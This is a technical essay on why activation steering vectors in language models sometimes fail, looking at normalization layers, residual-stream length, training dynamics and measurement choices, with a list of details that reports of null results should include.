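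To locate the loss, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at each step between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. A vector placed just after layer 25's input norm largely closed the gap. They concluded that this norm limits the effect of a vector passing through it.

Qwen2.5's norm is described as a LayerNorm, but it is an RMSNorm, as *Angular Steering* notes. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so mean subtraction can't have caused the dip, and centring the vector would not have helped. RMSNorm alone doesn't explain the dip either, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also uses it and showed nothing similar in the same experiment.

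Three explanations involving the norm remain. The norm's gain may be small on the coordinates that a useful vector needs. The residual stream may be so long at this depth that adding the vector barely changes its direction. Or a good vector may exist, but the norm may make it hard to find by training. The last two are linked because a longer stream needs a longer vector, which takes more steps to build when the vectors start at zero and the optimizer, Adam, moves each entry by a roughly fixed amount per step.

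Neither the gain nor the length fully explains the null result. A vector added after layer 24 passes through layer 25's input norm before the attention sublayer, but it also stays in the stream, which feeds layer 25's MLP and the two remaining layers. Training could therefore have found the vector that worked so well after layer 25. That vector would fail one layer earlier only if layer 25 responded to it in a harmful way. The stream's length usually grows gradually, so if it were unusually large at layers 23 and 24, it should have caused trouble at layers 22 and 25 as well.

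An edit's success after the norm doesn't rule out that a fixed vector in the stream could work. Attention weights sum to one, so adding the same vector to the value input at every token makes attention write one fixed vector to the stream. Much of the successful edit may therefore be ordinary steering, applied slightly later.

Measurements by Sinii and colleagues give some support to the training explanation. For each vector, they compared the shift it caused at later layers with the vectors trained there. Between adjacent layers, the cosine similarity was usually between 0.24 and 0.56. It was highest from layer 23 to 24, at 0.68, and lowest from layer 24 to 25, at 0.17. Training had evidently produced much the same solution at the two weak layers, 23 and 24, and a different one at layer 25. This could mean that training got stuck, but it could also mean that layer 25 reacts badly to the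 better vector. A few more experiments could distinguish between these explanations.

| Explanation | Test | Result if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Train a vector after the division but before γ | The score stays low there and recovers only after γ |
| Stream length | Multiply the trained layer-24 vector by 2, 5 and 10 | The score rises towards 38 |
| Training | Add the finished layer-25 vector after layer 24 | The score is far above 21 without more training |
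| Harmful response from attention | Do the same, but let layer 25's attention read the unsteered stream | The score is high only with this change |

Only the gain test requires new training. The original training is also worth repeating with other random seeds, because the three seeds behind each score varied only the evaluation. Two bad layers in a row make bad luck less likely but don't rule it out.

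### Rival explanations

Most failed steering probably has nothing to do with normalization. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and some respond to steering much more reliably than others. The model and its norms are the same throughout, so the norms can't explain the differences by themselves.

Braun found that steering worked better when the activation differences that make up the steering vector pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along that vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

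Normalization may still contribute to the first pattern through the vector's length. Difference vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If each has length L and their average pairwise cosine similarity is ρ, the average of many of them has length about L√ρ. With L = 10, a similarity of 0.64 gives a vector of length 8, and a similarity of 0.04 gives one of length 2. At the same α, the shorter vector turns the stream about a quarter as far, unless the experimenter rescales it. If the vector works once the angles are matched, it was too short, but if it still fails, its direction is probably wrong.

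Results for individual prompts also help show whether normalization explains a null result. Normalization that removes most of a steering vector pushes its effect towards zero on every prompt. But Braun notes that steering can work on some prompts and backfire on others. If clear gains and clear losses average to zero, the null result needs another explanation.

A null result may come from the measurement rather than from normalization. On a new set of factual claims, Luo and colleagues' vector for Qwen shifted the model's preference between answers in the intended direction, but accuracy barely changed because few answers went from wrong to right. They also used another language model to judge generated text, and it scored 0.56 on a reliability check that required 0.80. Logit differences between the relevant answers are a better first measurement than accuracy or a language model's judgments.

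Finally, α may be too large, beyond the peak in the probability of the concept words. Testing several strengths costs little and catches this.

### What to report

A null result is much more useful if readers can rule out these causes themselves. A report should state:

- whether the model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, where each norm sits, and where the edit enters relative to it
- the inert share of the vector, if the model uses LayerNorm
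- the angle by which the edit turned the stream, with its range across tokens and with the first token listed separately
- the number of random vectors and how their strength was matched, along with the result for a vector known to work
- the numerical precision, the library version, and whether the software folded or centred the weights (in TransformerLens, the settings `fold_ln` and `center_writing_weights`)

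A short paragraph is enough to report the test, as in this example with invented numbers: "We added the vector after layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, which has LayerNorm before every sublayer, using the original weights in 32-bit precision. The vector's inert share was 2%. It rotated the residual stream by 14° on average (10° to 19° across tokens, except for 1° at the first token). The sentiment score rose by 0.02, and 40 of 99 random centred vectors at the same angle raised it more. A vector for French, also at 14°, raised the share of French text from 0% to 85%."
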